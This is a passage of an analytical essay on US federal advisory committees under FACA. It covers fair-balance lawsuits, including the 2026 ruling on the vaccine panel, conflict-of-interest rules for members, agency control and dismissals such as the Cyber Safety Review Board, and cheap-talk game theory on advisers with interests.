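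*The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a law review article by Walters, suggests a possible compromise in which courts would focus on how the agency deliberated about balance. A judge could then recognize that an agency had never considered balance without having to know the right mix of viewpoints.

### The rulings of 2026

In the vaccine case, Murphy ruled in March 2026 that the medical groups suing Kennedy were likely to prove that his new committee broke the Act. The committee's charter required expertise in vaccines or immunisation, but Murphy found that at most six of its fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Several of the others were accomplished in different fields, such as psychiatry and heart disease in children. One was a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both within months of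 his appointment.

Murphy also used the appointment process as evidence. The agency had not advertised the posts in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and had ignored its own online application system. He also relied on the committee's membership balance plan, which still applied even though the general requirement to have one had lapsed. A plaintiff challenging a newer committee may have no such plan to compare with the agency's actions.

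This approach avoids some of Silberman's difficulty, since a judge can compare members' careers with a charter more easily than sort their viewpoints. It would not help much against a committee of well-qualified people who all want the same thing, such as five chemical executives who easily pass a test of expertise in running chemical plants.

The plaintiffs had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines, an argument under the Act's rule against inappropriate influence. Murphy did not need to decide that point and did not. Claims under that rule have fared poorly in court. Silberman thought the rule concerned outside pressure on an existing committee and probably not the choice of members. Friedman was willing to apply it to membership, but did not think six food-company employees among eighteen members amounted to domination. In *Young v. United States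 Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), two scientists invoked the same rule and the balance requirement against the Biden administration, alleging that the agency had purged its air-quality committees to get advice that suited its climate policy.

Deciding how to remedy a violation can be as hard as establishing one. Murphy blocked thirteen of Kennedy's appointees from serving, which left the vaccine committee without enough members to act. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief appeal judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them. The Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the government said it could not safely appoint anyone else while a court might block them too. The committee had already cancelled two meetings.

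Most private health plans must fully cover the vaccines the committee recommends, so its silence has had consequences for patients. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for a newly approved flu vaccine because his insurer would not cover it without a recommendation. Enforcing the balance rule probably protected patients from poorly grounded advice, but it also left the agency with no committee to advise it.

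An agency can try to avoid these rules by denying that its group is an advisory committee. The Department of Energy did this with its Climate Working Group, which it set up as part of an effort to overturn an official finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous. A federal judge rejected the argument in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports.

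### Representative or special government employee

A balanced committee can still include a member with $2 million at stake in its advice. Hale's legal obligations depend on the capacity in which the agency appoints her.

As a representative member, she would speak for an outside interest, in this case the chemical industry. She would be expected to be partial, and the law would not treat her as a government employee. As a special government employee, she would instead owe the government her own best judgement. This status covers people who work for the government temporarily, for up to 130 days in a year, with or without pay. Most of the ethics rules for government staff apply to them, sometimes in a milder form.

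The agency ought to appoint her as a representative if it wants to know which rule the industry could accept. If it wants to know whether yearly inspections would prevent explosions, it should appoint her as a special government employee or appoint someone else.

The main conflict-of-interest rule is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It bars government employees from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which they knowingly have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or employer also count. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offence was wilful. The law does not apply to representative members.

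The criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to committee members only when they work on a "particular matter", so it restricts them less when the committee's subject is broad. The term covers a decision about one company or a rule for an identifiable group such as chemical manufacturers, but not broad policy that affects a large and varied range of people. A committee on chemical plant inspections therefore falls within the law, but a committee on the country's general approach to industrial safety might not.

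A special government employee discloses her finances to the agency, usually in a confidential report, and ethics officials check for conflicts of interest. If they find one, she can sell the asset, recuse herself from both the discussion and the vote, or obtain a waiver allowing her to take part despite the conflict.

Section 208 contains a special waiver for members of advisory committees. The official who appoints the member reviews her disclosure report and certifies in writing that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. For ordinary government employees, the usual waiver requires a finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. A committee member can therefore get a waiver despite a very large interest if the agency's need for her is great enough. An official will not find that need difficult to certify when the industry employs most of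 the people who understand it. Members of the public can request a copy of the waiver if they know it exists.

### Hale's shares under each status

Suppose the committee's first vote is on whether every chemical plant should have an annual inspection. The extra stoppages would reduce the profits of Hale's company and probably its share price.

If Hale is a representative, she argues against the proposal and votes. She does not have to sell any assets or file the disclosure report that the ethics rules require of employees. The other members know which company she runs, but they may not know how much of it she owns. They also may not know that she has shares in a firm that makes inspection equipment, which would give her a reason to vote for the proposal.

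If Hale is a special government employee, both her job and her shares create a conflict. Ethics regulations exempt the conflict from her job if the matter affects her employer only as part of a class of companies, and annual inspections for every plant would normally qualify. The exemption does not cover her shares in the company, and her $2 million stake is far above the small holdings that the regulations exempt separately. She therefore has to sell the shares, stay out of the vote or get a waiver.

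If she sells the shares, she can vote on inspections for the whole industry while the company still pays her salary. That is rather generous, since her salary and bonus may well depend on the same profits. If the committee later considers whether to exempt one of her company's plants, her job disqualifies her too, and she needs a waiver to take part.

| | Representative | Special government employee |
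|---|---|---|
| What she contributes | The industry's position | Her own judgement |
| Financial disclosure under employee ethics rules | None | A report to the agency |
| Annual inspections for all plants | May vote | May vote after selling her shares or with a waiver |
| Exemption for her company's own plant | May vote | May vote only with a waiver |

### What GAO found in 2004

Representative status is easier for both the agency and the executive. The agency has no disclosure report to review or waiver to write, and the executive can keep her shares without risking prosecution under section 208. This creates a temptation to classify people as representatives when they are not.

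There were about 950 federal advisory committees when GAO published *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004). The report found that three of the agencies it examined had long appointed essentially all their committee members as representatives. Some of these members were there to give their own expert judgement and should have been appointed as special government employees. GAO partly blamed unclear guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics rules across the executive branch.

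When an agency mislabels an expert as a representative, both of the usual protections are lost. The other members know whose side a true representative is on, and the agency can appoint someone from the opposite side. Ethics officials check special government employees for conflicts. The mislabelled expert looks neutral to the other members, but no ethics official has checked her finances.

GAO also recommended better ways of choosing members. Agencies could ask the public for nominations, use a clear process to review candidates' viewpoints and conflicts, and interview them before appointment. Leath, writing for a scientific audience, noted that GAO did not say how wide a range of views a committee needed to be balanced. The same question had divided the judges in 1989.

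The ethics office responded to GAO's criticisms within months. In a memorandum to agency ethics officials that July, *SGEs and Representatives on Federal Advisory*, Glynn (2004) explained the difference between special government employees and representatives. The word "represent" had caused some of the confusion. A chemist may loosely "represent" chemistry on a committee, but a field of knowledge has no position for her to put forward. She is there for her own judgement, so she should be a special government employee.

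Clearer guidance did not solve the problem. GAO testified to Congress in 2008 that some agencies might still be using representative appointments inappropriately, and discussed changes to the Act that could better protect independence and balance. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer advocacy group, complained in *Twisted Advice* that many committees still had members with significant financial conflicts, despite the ethics office's guidance and two critical GAO reports. CSPI campaigns on this issue, so it had a strong incentive to look for bad cases. Some of those conflicts may also have been lawful, since a properly appointed representative or a member with a waiver may have a large financial interest.

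### Separate committees for industry and labour

When members openly represent interests, the government still has to decide whether to put opposing interests on the same committee. The American trade advisory system, which Congress created in the Trade Act of 1974, mostly puts business and labour on separate committees.

The top committee has up to 45 members, represents business, labour, farming and consumer interests, and advises on overall trade policy. Below it, union leaders sit on a separate Labor Advisory Committee, and company representatives sit on committees for particular industries, such as steel. Under the Act, the industry committees should represent labour as well as business in their sector as far as practicable, so Congress did not require this separation.

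Business has most of the seats. In 2014 the Washington Post counted 566 members across the whole system, including 306 from private companies and 174 from trade associations. Those two groups made up 85 per cent of the total, and unions about 5 per cent. These figures are more than a decade old, and they slightly understate labour's influence because nobody can outvote the unions on their own committee.

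The main benefit of a separate committee is that it writes its own report. When negotiators finish a trade agreement, the advisory committees report on it to the President, Congress and the U.S. Trade Representative, the official in charge of negotiations. In December 2015 the Labor Advisory Committee's report opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed agreement among twelve countries, and members of Congress who also opposed it could cite the report. On a mixed committee, the same union leaders would probably have written a dissent at the back of a report that supported the deal. The Obama administration still signed the agreement in February 2016.

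Separation does more harm earlier, while negotiators are still working on the details. A steel company can tell them what a tariff cut would do to employment at its mills, and no steelworker is in the room to dispute it. The Labor Advisory Committee can give its own opinion, but it has to cover every industry and cannot easily answer a claim it never heard. Gompers and Hillman had less control over what their commissions published, but they served alongside the industrialists.

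The courts are unlikely to change the arrangement. Public health groups sued over the trade committees' membership, and Smith held that neither the advisory committee law nor the Trade Act gave judges a meaningful standard for deciding who should sit. A union that wants a seat on the steel committee therefore has to persuade the same officials the committee advises, because they make the appointments.

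## How the government controls a body it appoints

Government officials decide what an advisory committee studies, when it meets, what information it may see and how long it lasts. Most of the detailed rules are in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the federal regulation that accompanies FACA.

### The charter and the expiry date

Besides favouring some candidates, a charter limits what the committee may study and names the official who will receive its advice. Suppose the agency that appointed Ruth Hale would rather not hear that chemical plants need annual inspections. It can charter her committee to study how to make inspections cheaper. Officials could then set aside even strong opinions from members on how often inspections should happen as outside the charter, without having to debate the risk of explosions.

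An agency that wants to keep a committee it chose to set up for longer than the usual two years must state in writing that the committee is essential and that no other source could supply the advice. It must also summarise what the committee has achieved. Because the agency makes this case itself, it can let a committee it dislikes lapse by not making the case, without having to dismiss any members.

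An agency cannot do this to a committee that Congress or the President ordered it to create. It can amend the charter of one of its own committees if it considers a provision inaccurate or obsolete, but it has to announce the change publicly.

### The chair, the agenda and the official in the room

FACA does not require a chair from outside government. The president's science adviser has always chaired or co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an arrangement that *Public advocates, private advisors* describes as uncommon. Officials on other committees more often have no vote. The science adviser was the only chair under George H. W. Bush and in Donald Trump's first term, while other presidents added one or two co-chairs from outside government. The chairs schedule the council's meetings, assign members to working groups and run the sessions.

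Under the U.S. Code, an advisory committee can meet only if a designated federal officer has called or approved the meeting, and only while that officer or another designated official is present. The official present can adjourn the meeting if they think the public interest requires it. The officer also approves the agenda, except for presidential committees. An American official could use the agenda to keep a committee from considering annual inspections, much as the company heads on the invented chemical board used it to keep the subject from the minister.

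Presidential committees have more freedom on paper than in practice. The science council's members can suggest topics, but the science adviser approves them in consultation with the president and the White House chief of staff. President Joe Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate serious computer security failures. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of the department's cybersecurity agency could assign it a case, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026).

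The rule against inappropriate influence ought to limit this kind of steering, but each agency writes its own procedures for applying it, and the regulation creates no right that a committee or its members can enforce in court. The minutes are probably a better protection because they must describe what the committee discussed and concluded, and the chair certifies them. An officer who cuts off an awkward discussion therefore leaves some trace of it.

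### Money, staff and secrets

The agency normally pays for a committee's staff, meetings and travel. In 1991 the science council needed more money. According to a letter by William Wells, then chief of staff of the White House science office, the budget director made the science adviser, Allan Bromley, tell a senator that the money would have to come out of a major space programme, knowing this would embarrass him. Wells worked for Bromley, so his account of the budget director's motives may be one-sided. But money was certainly short, and by the late 1990s the council's leaders wanted to cut its full meetings to two a year.

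A small budget limits how many questions a committee can study and probably makes its members rely more on the agency's own analysis. Agencies must keep records of what each committee costs, so outsiders can see which ones are short of money. Congress can also restrict funding. In a dispute over contacts with Chinese officials, it cut the White House science office's budget by a third in the 2012 fiscal year, and the Department of Energy took over paying for the council.

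The government also decides which advisers may see secret information. Members of Obama's science council received security clearances and held some meetings in secure rooms. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), whose writer worked with two Department of Homeland Security (DHS) committees, recounts that one eminent expert missed some meetings on cybersecurity because his clearance had lapsed. The White House had asked for temporary clearances but gave way when the department objected that the rules did not allow them.

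Nobody seems to have meant to exclude that expert. But an official who wanted to exclude a critic could do it by delaying the paperwork for the critic's security clearance. FACA gives members no right to a clearance, so the main check is that officials who keep secrets from their advisers tend to get worse advice.

### Closed meetings, subcommittees and publication

The President or the agency head can close all or part of a committee meeting for reasons that open-government law allows, such as national security, but must put the reasons in writing. The committee must still keep minutes, and it must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

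Under George H. W. Bush, White House lawyers concluded that Bromley could chair the science council and, as head of the science office, also close its meetings. The council held eleven closed meetings in three years. In 1992 a group of publishers sued, and the government had to release the council's agendas and minutes. It also published all seven of the council's reports at once that December, when the Bush administration had only a month left to act on them.

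The council closed only one full meeting in the next sixteen years, but all 46 of its meetings under Obama had a closed part. *Public advocates, private advisors* makes a reasonable case that privacy lets members speak candidly and may improve their advice. An executive may admit a weakness in his industry more readily when no reporter is listening. Privacy does less to make members independent of the executive branch, because its officials are still in the room.

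Subcommittees that report only to their parent committee are exempt from most of FACA's requirements. If the parent adopts their advice without further deliberation, their meetings must follow the open-meeting rules, but a short discussion before the vote may be enough to avoid this. *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, an assessment from FACA's early years, describes closed study panels that kept no minutes and withheld their working papers, even though open committees used their conclusions. A former senior official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that if this closed deliberation continued, the agency's Science Advisory Board would "rapidly squander its credibility".

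The public has a right to inspect a committee's reports and working papers, but officials may have influenced the text before the public sees it. Bromley sent the science council's draft reports to cabinet members for comment. The comments may have corrected mistakes, but they also showed the council which recommendations the cabinet disliked while there was still time to drop them.

### Advisory groups outside the Act

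Officials who want to avoid FACA's duties can argue that one of the regulation's exemptions applies, which cover groups that meet to exchange facts, meetings where people give advice as individuals, and committees that mainly carry out decisions.

The Energy Department relied on the first of these exemptions for its Climate Working Group. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose its five members, all of whom questioned mainstream climate science. The group met in secret at least eighteen times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The department argued that the members had only exchanged facts with officials, and that the case no longer mattered because it had disbanded the group soon after the lawsuit began. Judge William Young rejected both arguments on 30 January 2026 because the group had given the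 department policy advice and recommendations.

The ruling had few consequences for the department. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Young considered the harm repaired once the government had disclosed the group's records. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. Volcovici's *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law* reports that the department said the group's report remained in the public record. The department had published the report in July 2025, on the day the EPA formally proposed to repeal its finding on greenhouse gases, so the advice had been in use for six months before the judgment.

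A newer case is Project Meridian, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026 to recommend weapons and technologies for future wars. Its members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both lead major defence contractors. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November. They allege in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) that the project is an advisory committee operating illegally behind closed doors. Scott Amey, a critic quoted in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), said the department was trying to present the project as "some kind of contractor-like service".

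The department may have a good answer to the critics' claims. But Hegseth wants the final recommendations by 28 January 2027, and if this case moves no faster than the climate one, he will have them before a judge decides whether the group was lawful.

### Dismissal and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Whoever appoints the members of an advisory committee can dismiss them at any time, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of every advisory committee in his department. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that his memo cited the "misuse of resources" and invited members to reapply. A spokesperson said the department would no longer tolerate committees that pushed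 agendas undermining national security, constitutional rights or "the President's agenda".

The dismissals emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had about twenty members from government and industry. Homeland Security had exempted it from FACA because its subject was sensitive, so it did not have to meet in public. Its private-sector members included Heather Adkins, a vice president at Google, and Chris Krebs, an executive at the security company SentinelOne. Krebs had resigned from the board two days before the memo.

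The board had shown that a group with industry members could harshly criticize a very large company. In April 2024 it reported on how hackers linked to China had broken into senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. It blamed the breach on "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and called for an overhaul of the company's security culture, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*.

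That severity is weaker evidence of independence from industry than it looks, because Google and SentinelOne both compete with Microsoft. The board used recusals to deal with such conflicts. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, still complained in 2025 that the board had no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest, and asked the department to review its structure before appointing anyone new.

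When Huffman dismissed its members, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a China-linked group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. One dismissed member told Axios that the review was at an early stage (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member thought any new members would probably have to start again.

Huffman dismissed every member, so it is hard to show that he meant to stop this inquiry. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that replacing members was fairly standard when administrations changed, though she regretted any harm to the review. Mark Green, the Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, argued that the new leadership should get to decide the board's future. These are fair points about the first few weeks, but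 a normal handover ends with new members, and the board was still empty in November 2026.

In Executive Order 14217 of 19 February 2025, Trump went further and told senior officials to identify unnecessary advisory committees to close. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* lists eight Homeland Security bodies, including the department's AI safety board, that the department said on 12 March it would close. Closing a committee is more final than dismissing its members, because a successor needs a new charter before it can meet. The Cyber Safety Review Board was not among the eight, so it still existed but had no members.

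An agency can dismiss members, but it must still follow the balance rule when it replaces them. Murphy relied on that rule to block Kennedy's vaccine appointees, and Kennedy's supporters objected that the secretary had complete control over membership. Other courts have been much more lenient. In July 2026 Judge John Cronan dismissed a challenge to Trump's Religious Liberty Commission, in a ruling excerpted in Reason's *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging Religious Liberty Commission Isn't "Fairly Balanced"* (2026). He thought Congress probably wanted courts to police only extreme cases, such as an agency announcing that it would exclude all but one point of view.

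### When publicity and resignation work

Members without a veto can still embarrass people by publishing what they find. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not fine Microsoft or compel it to hand over documents, but its report triggered major changes at the company, according to SecurityWeek. Publicity worked there because the board finished its inquiry, the government was willing to release the report, and Microsoft had customers to reassure. Publicity is much less useful against the government, which controls the release. A week after their dismissal, most of the board's former members had said nothing publicly about it, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*.

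Members can also leave as a group, as those of the Business Advisory Council did. The council's members were heads of large companies, and it had advised the Commerce Department since 1933, mostly in private. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy's commerce secretary, Luther Hodges, wanted the council to admit more small businesses and open its meetings with officials to reporters. That July it instead cut its ties with the department and renamed itself the Business Council.

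Kennedy wanted the confidence of big business, and his officials were soon attending the council's meetings again. The executives were able to keep their access and avoid the new rules because they had their own organisation and money, and because the administration needed them more than they needed an official title. The public gained nothing from their independence from the government, which they had used to protect their private access to it. Executives could do the same today, since FACA does not cover a committee that outsiders create and the government does not manage or control.

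Trump's business councils of 2017 had less leverage. The Strategic and Policy Forum consisted mainly of company heads, while the manufacturing council also included Richard Trumka, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Elon Musk, who sat on both, resigned in June after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. Disney's chief executive, Robert Iger, left the forum for the same reason, but Trump did not reverse his decision.

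In August, a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, ended in the killing of a counter-protester, and Trump blamed both sides. Kenneth Frazier, the head of the drug company Merck, resigned from the manufacturing council. Trump attacked him publicly and claimed he had plenty of executives to replace those who left. More executives resigned over the next two days, as did Trumka. On 16 August the members of the forum agreed to disband it, and Trump then announced that he was ending both the forum and the manufacturing council.

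The resignations ended the councils but did not reverse the policy or the remarks that had prompted members to leave. Both bodies were useful to Trump mainly because they showed that prominent people supported him, so he lost most of that value when many members left together and gave the same reason. A single departure does less damage. Resignations in protest also seem to be rare. Only twelve members of the president's science council left before their terms ended between 1990 and the end of Trump's first presidency, and most of them went to senior government posts or other high-level committees.

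Resignation is least useful on a committee whose members were appointed for their expertise. If the union leader on the chemical board resigns over the three-year rule, the five remaining members, all company heads, will send the minister a unanimous report.

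## What a decision-maker can learn from advisers with an interest

A minister may learn something useful even from a unanimous report by five company heads. Economists have worked out how much, under strict assumptions, in the theory of "cheap talk", which covers statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the basic model.

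The model has one adviser and one decision-maker. In its standard version, the adviser knows a fact, represented by a number between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker considers every value equally likely. She wants her decision to match the fact. The adviser wants the decision to be higher than the fact by a fixed amount b, the bias, which both of them know. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and the one they wanted. The adviser can say anything, and the decision-maker cannot commit in advance to how she will respond.

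In the chemical board example, suppose the minister no longer insists on annual inspections. She wants the interval that best balances safety and cost, but knows only that it lies between one year (0 on the scale) and five years (1). Ruth Hale, who runs one of the companies, knows the right interval and is for now the only adviser. She wants an interval longer than the right one, by one year for each 0.25 of bias.

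### Why vague advice survives

If the minister believed any figure Hale gave, Hale would add her bias to it. The minister would expect this and subtract the bias, so Hale would add more, and soon the minister could learn nothing from her figures.

Vaguer advice is more credible. Suppose Hale's bias is 0.2 (0.8 years), and she says only "short" or "long". The minister responds to "short" with 1.2 years and to "long" with 3.2. If the right interval is 1.2 years, Hale would like 2.0, which is closer to 1.2 than to 3.2, so she says "short", which is true. If the right interval were 1.4 years, she would want 2.2, halfway between the two responses, and would be indifferent. "Short" therefore means anything from 1 to 1.4 years, and "long" means anything from 1.4 to 5. The minister learns a lot from "short", which Hale would rather not say, and very little from "long".

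Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser always divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which one contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

### How much gets through

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at MIT, derives the rule for where the intervals end. Each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b. Since the widths have to add up to 1, only so many intervals fit, and a larger bias leaves room for fewer. The greatest number of distinguishable messages, N, is the smallest integer that is at least

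−1/2 + 1/2·√(1 + 2/b)

The minister's remaining uncertainty is the variance, which here equals the average squared error of her decision. With no advice she picks the middle of the range and the variance is 1/12. With N messages it falls to

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the error that N equal intervals would leave. The second is the extra error because the intervals are unequal.

- With b = 0.05, Hale wants the interval about two and a half months too long. The first formula gives 2.70, so she can send three messages, with divisions at roughly 1.5 and 2.9 years. The remaining variance is 0.0159, so her advice removes about 81% of the uncertainty.
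- With b = 0.2, the formula gives 1.16, so she has two messages. The remaining variance is 0.0608, and her advice removes about 27%.
- With b = 0.25, the formula gives exactly 1. A single message that she would send whatever the facts conveys nothing, and the same is true at any higher bias.

On these figures, conflict-of-interest rules could make advice more informative. If selling her shares cut Hale's bias from 0.2 to 0.05, the minister would learn three times as much from her. Disclosure also helps, because the minister needs to know Hale's bias to interpret her advice. If she secretly owned part of a firm that makes inspection equipment, the minister would correct for the wrong bias.

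Hale loses too. Her average loss is the minister's remaining variance plus b², so she would be better off if she could bind herself to honesty before learning the facts. The formulas give the best case, but there is always another equilibrium in which the minister ignores Hale and she has no reason to say anything meaningful. Wolitzky describes later work that supports expecting the most informative outcome, partly because an adviser known to want long intervals should be believable when she admits that the right one is very short.

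### A second adviser

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) describes a decision-maker who consults two informed advisers in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, she gains nothing by consulting both and might as well consult only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. A single round still does not reveal everything the advisers know, but a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may.

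All five company heads want longer intervals than the minister does. If Hale exaggerates how long a reactor can safely run, the other four have little reason to correct her, even though they compete with her for customers. Adding a sixth executive would make the report look better supported without making it more informative.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. Krishna and Morgan assume that the advisers all know the same fact. Real executives know different plants, so a second one may bring new knowledge even if she is no more candid than the first. Rivals can also have opposed interests on some questions. If Hale's safety equipment is more advanced than her rivals', she is a useful check on them when they argue against a strict rule. The minister should therefore ask which way each member leans on each question, and the same applies to a board of rival AI developers.

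The union leader wants short intervals between reactor inspections, which sets him against the executives, and he knows much of what they know because his members run the reactors. His advice on inspections may be more useful to the minister than that of several executives. But she can partly predict his dissent, since he would object to many long intervals whatever the facts. She learns more if he agrees that a three-year interval is safe, or if an executive concedes that it is not.

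A union leader on an advisory board won't have interests opposed to the executives' on every question. If the minister asks whether to close an old plant, the union leader may defend his members' jobs as firmly as Hale defends her profits. Samuel Gompers and Sidney Hillman disagreed with the industrialists about hours and labour law, but neither had an obvious reason to want fewer defence orders. A board considering whether an industry should shrink might need a member from outside that industry, such as someone who lives near the plants.

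*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which advisers reveal less when there are more of them or when the decision-maker has better information of her own, which can leave her worse off.

### Asking about something else

A decision-maker can also choose questions on which the adviser's bias matters less. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so praise for both goods is worthless. But he can credibly report which is better, because he does not mind which one the buyer takes. His report raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains as well.

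The minister could similarly ask Hale which of two equally expensive safety measures would prevent more accidents. Hale may resist paying for either, but if she has to pay for one, she has little reason to lie about which works better. Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, because it depends on the adviser being indifferent between the options. If Hale's company already sells one of the measures, her ranking is no longer credible.

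### Handing over the decision

Since Hale withholds information to influence the minister's decision, the minister could let Hale decide instead. Hale would then use everything she knows, but would always choose an interval b longer than the minister wants. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that a decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

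In the model's standard version, delegation leaves an average squared error of b², which is smaller than the error after advice whenever advice conveys anything. Even at a bias of 0.25, when Hale's advice conveys nothing, the minister would do better to let her decide than to choose three years without information. Delegation is worse than an uninformed choice only when the bias exceeds about 0.29, or 14 months.

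There is also a compromise, in which the minister lets Hale choose any interval up to a ceiling. Wolitzky gives the best ceiling as 1 − b, provided the bias is below one half. With a bias of 0.2, Hale could choose anything up to 4.2 years. Calculating the average squared error for each arrangement gives these reductions compared with having no adviser:

| Bias b | Hale advises | Hale decides | Hale decides under the best ceiling |
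|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 52% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0% | −8% | 35% |

This is a weak argument for letting chemical companies write their own inspection rules. The model puts no value on a minister's accountability to voters, and it assumes that the minister knows Hale's bias and that Hale's preferred interval changes with the facts. If Hale wants five years whatever the condition of the reactors, her advice is worthless, and if she makes the decision she will choose five years, or the ceiling if that is shorter. The ceiling is the more useful idea, because it lets a company apply its knowledge while the government keeps control of the outcomes it fears most.

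Delegation has less of an advantage when the decision is yes or no, such as whether to license a new plant. In the model in *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed decision-maker who receives informative advice gets the same outcome as if she had delegated. The adviser recommends approving the good projects and some bad ones, but not so many bad ones that the decision-maker would stop following the recommendation. A more biased adviser gets more bad projects approved.

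A minister might also hand over the decision but keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping the veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* uses a different model and finds that a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict, provided that the veto makes the agent drop poor proposals and that such proposals are likely enough. A veto over Hale's choice would therefore be most useful if she had many poor proposals that it would deter her from submitting. In both papers the decision-maker holds the veto, so neither result supports giving one to the board.

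### Where the model does not fit

The exact thresholds depend on the scale being bounded. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a class of distributions that includes the bell curve, there is no cap on the number of messages when the possible values have no limit in either direction, however large the bias. So 0.25 can't be assumed to be the point at which a real executive's advice becomes worthless. The finding that more closely aligned interests allow more informative advice is safer to apply to real boards.

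Some statements can be checked, which is a bigger departure from the model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach from 1981 in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. If Hale holds maintenance logs that she could hand over but not falsify, the minister can treat a refusal as bad news. Companies with fairly good logs then have a reason to publish them, which makes the remaining companies look worse if they don't, and in the simplest models all the information is disclosed. This works only if the minister knows that the logs exist. Many people also dislike lying in itself, so some advisers will be more honest than the cheap-talk model predicts.

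The model covers a single decision, but executives deal with the same ministry for years. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Olszewski in which an adviser reveals everything if she cares enough about seeming honest. On the chemical board, a reputation for honesty depends on the minister eventually finding out who was right. Corrosion may take ten years to cause an accident, and by then the committee may no longer exist. An adviser who mainly wants reappointment may instead build a reputation for agreeing with the minister.

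Board members also talk to each other, which the basic model leaves out. With one adviser, a longer conversation helps only a little. In Wolitzky's example, with a bias of 0.1, the adviser reveals something, chance decides whether the talks continue, and if they do she reveals more. This raises the share of uncertainty removed from 63% to 64%. Who decides after the discussion probably matters more. Dessein's *Why a Group Needs a Leader* compares a committee that votes after open discussion with one that leaves the decision to a leader. Leaving it to the leader reduces self-serving discussion and often leads to better decisions than majority vote. Decisions may improve further if somebody other than the leader runs the discussion. This is a reason to prefer an advisory board to one that decides by vote, though not necessarily an advisory board whose discussions the minister's own officials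 control.

Wolitzky notes that an adviser may be truthful in public if she would like to push two listeners in opposite directions. Hale might want the minister to think that frequent inspections would ruin her company, but want her shareholders to think that it could easily afford them. She can exaggerate the cost in a closed meeting, but doing so in an open one might lower the company's share price.

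For regulation, the most misleading assumption may be that the adviser already knows the fact. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models an adviser who chooses what to find out before giving advice, when finding out takes money or effort. She passes on everything she knows but has no incentive to become fully informed. Hale could answer every question about corrosion truthfully because her company had never measured it closely. More candour would not help the minister, who would have to order the measurements or pay somebody else to take them.

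## How independence has been measured, and what was found

The cheap-talk model assumes that the minister knows exactly how biased Ruth Hale is, but a real minister, or a citizen reading a committee's report, has to infer the bias. Researchers have used several kinds of evidence to do this, and each can make a committee look more or less independent than it is.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
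|---|---|---|
| Members' affiliations | Which interests have seats | Interests that a job title hides |
| Members' financial ties | Who could gain or lose money | Undeclared ties, and whether the money changed the advice |
| Members' votes | Whether people with ties vote differently | Influence on the discussion and on other members |
| Adoption of the advice | How often advice and decision match | Whether the advice caused the decision |
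| Gains to members' firms | What access may be worth | Whether the firm would have gained anyway |
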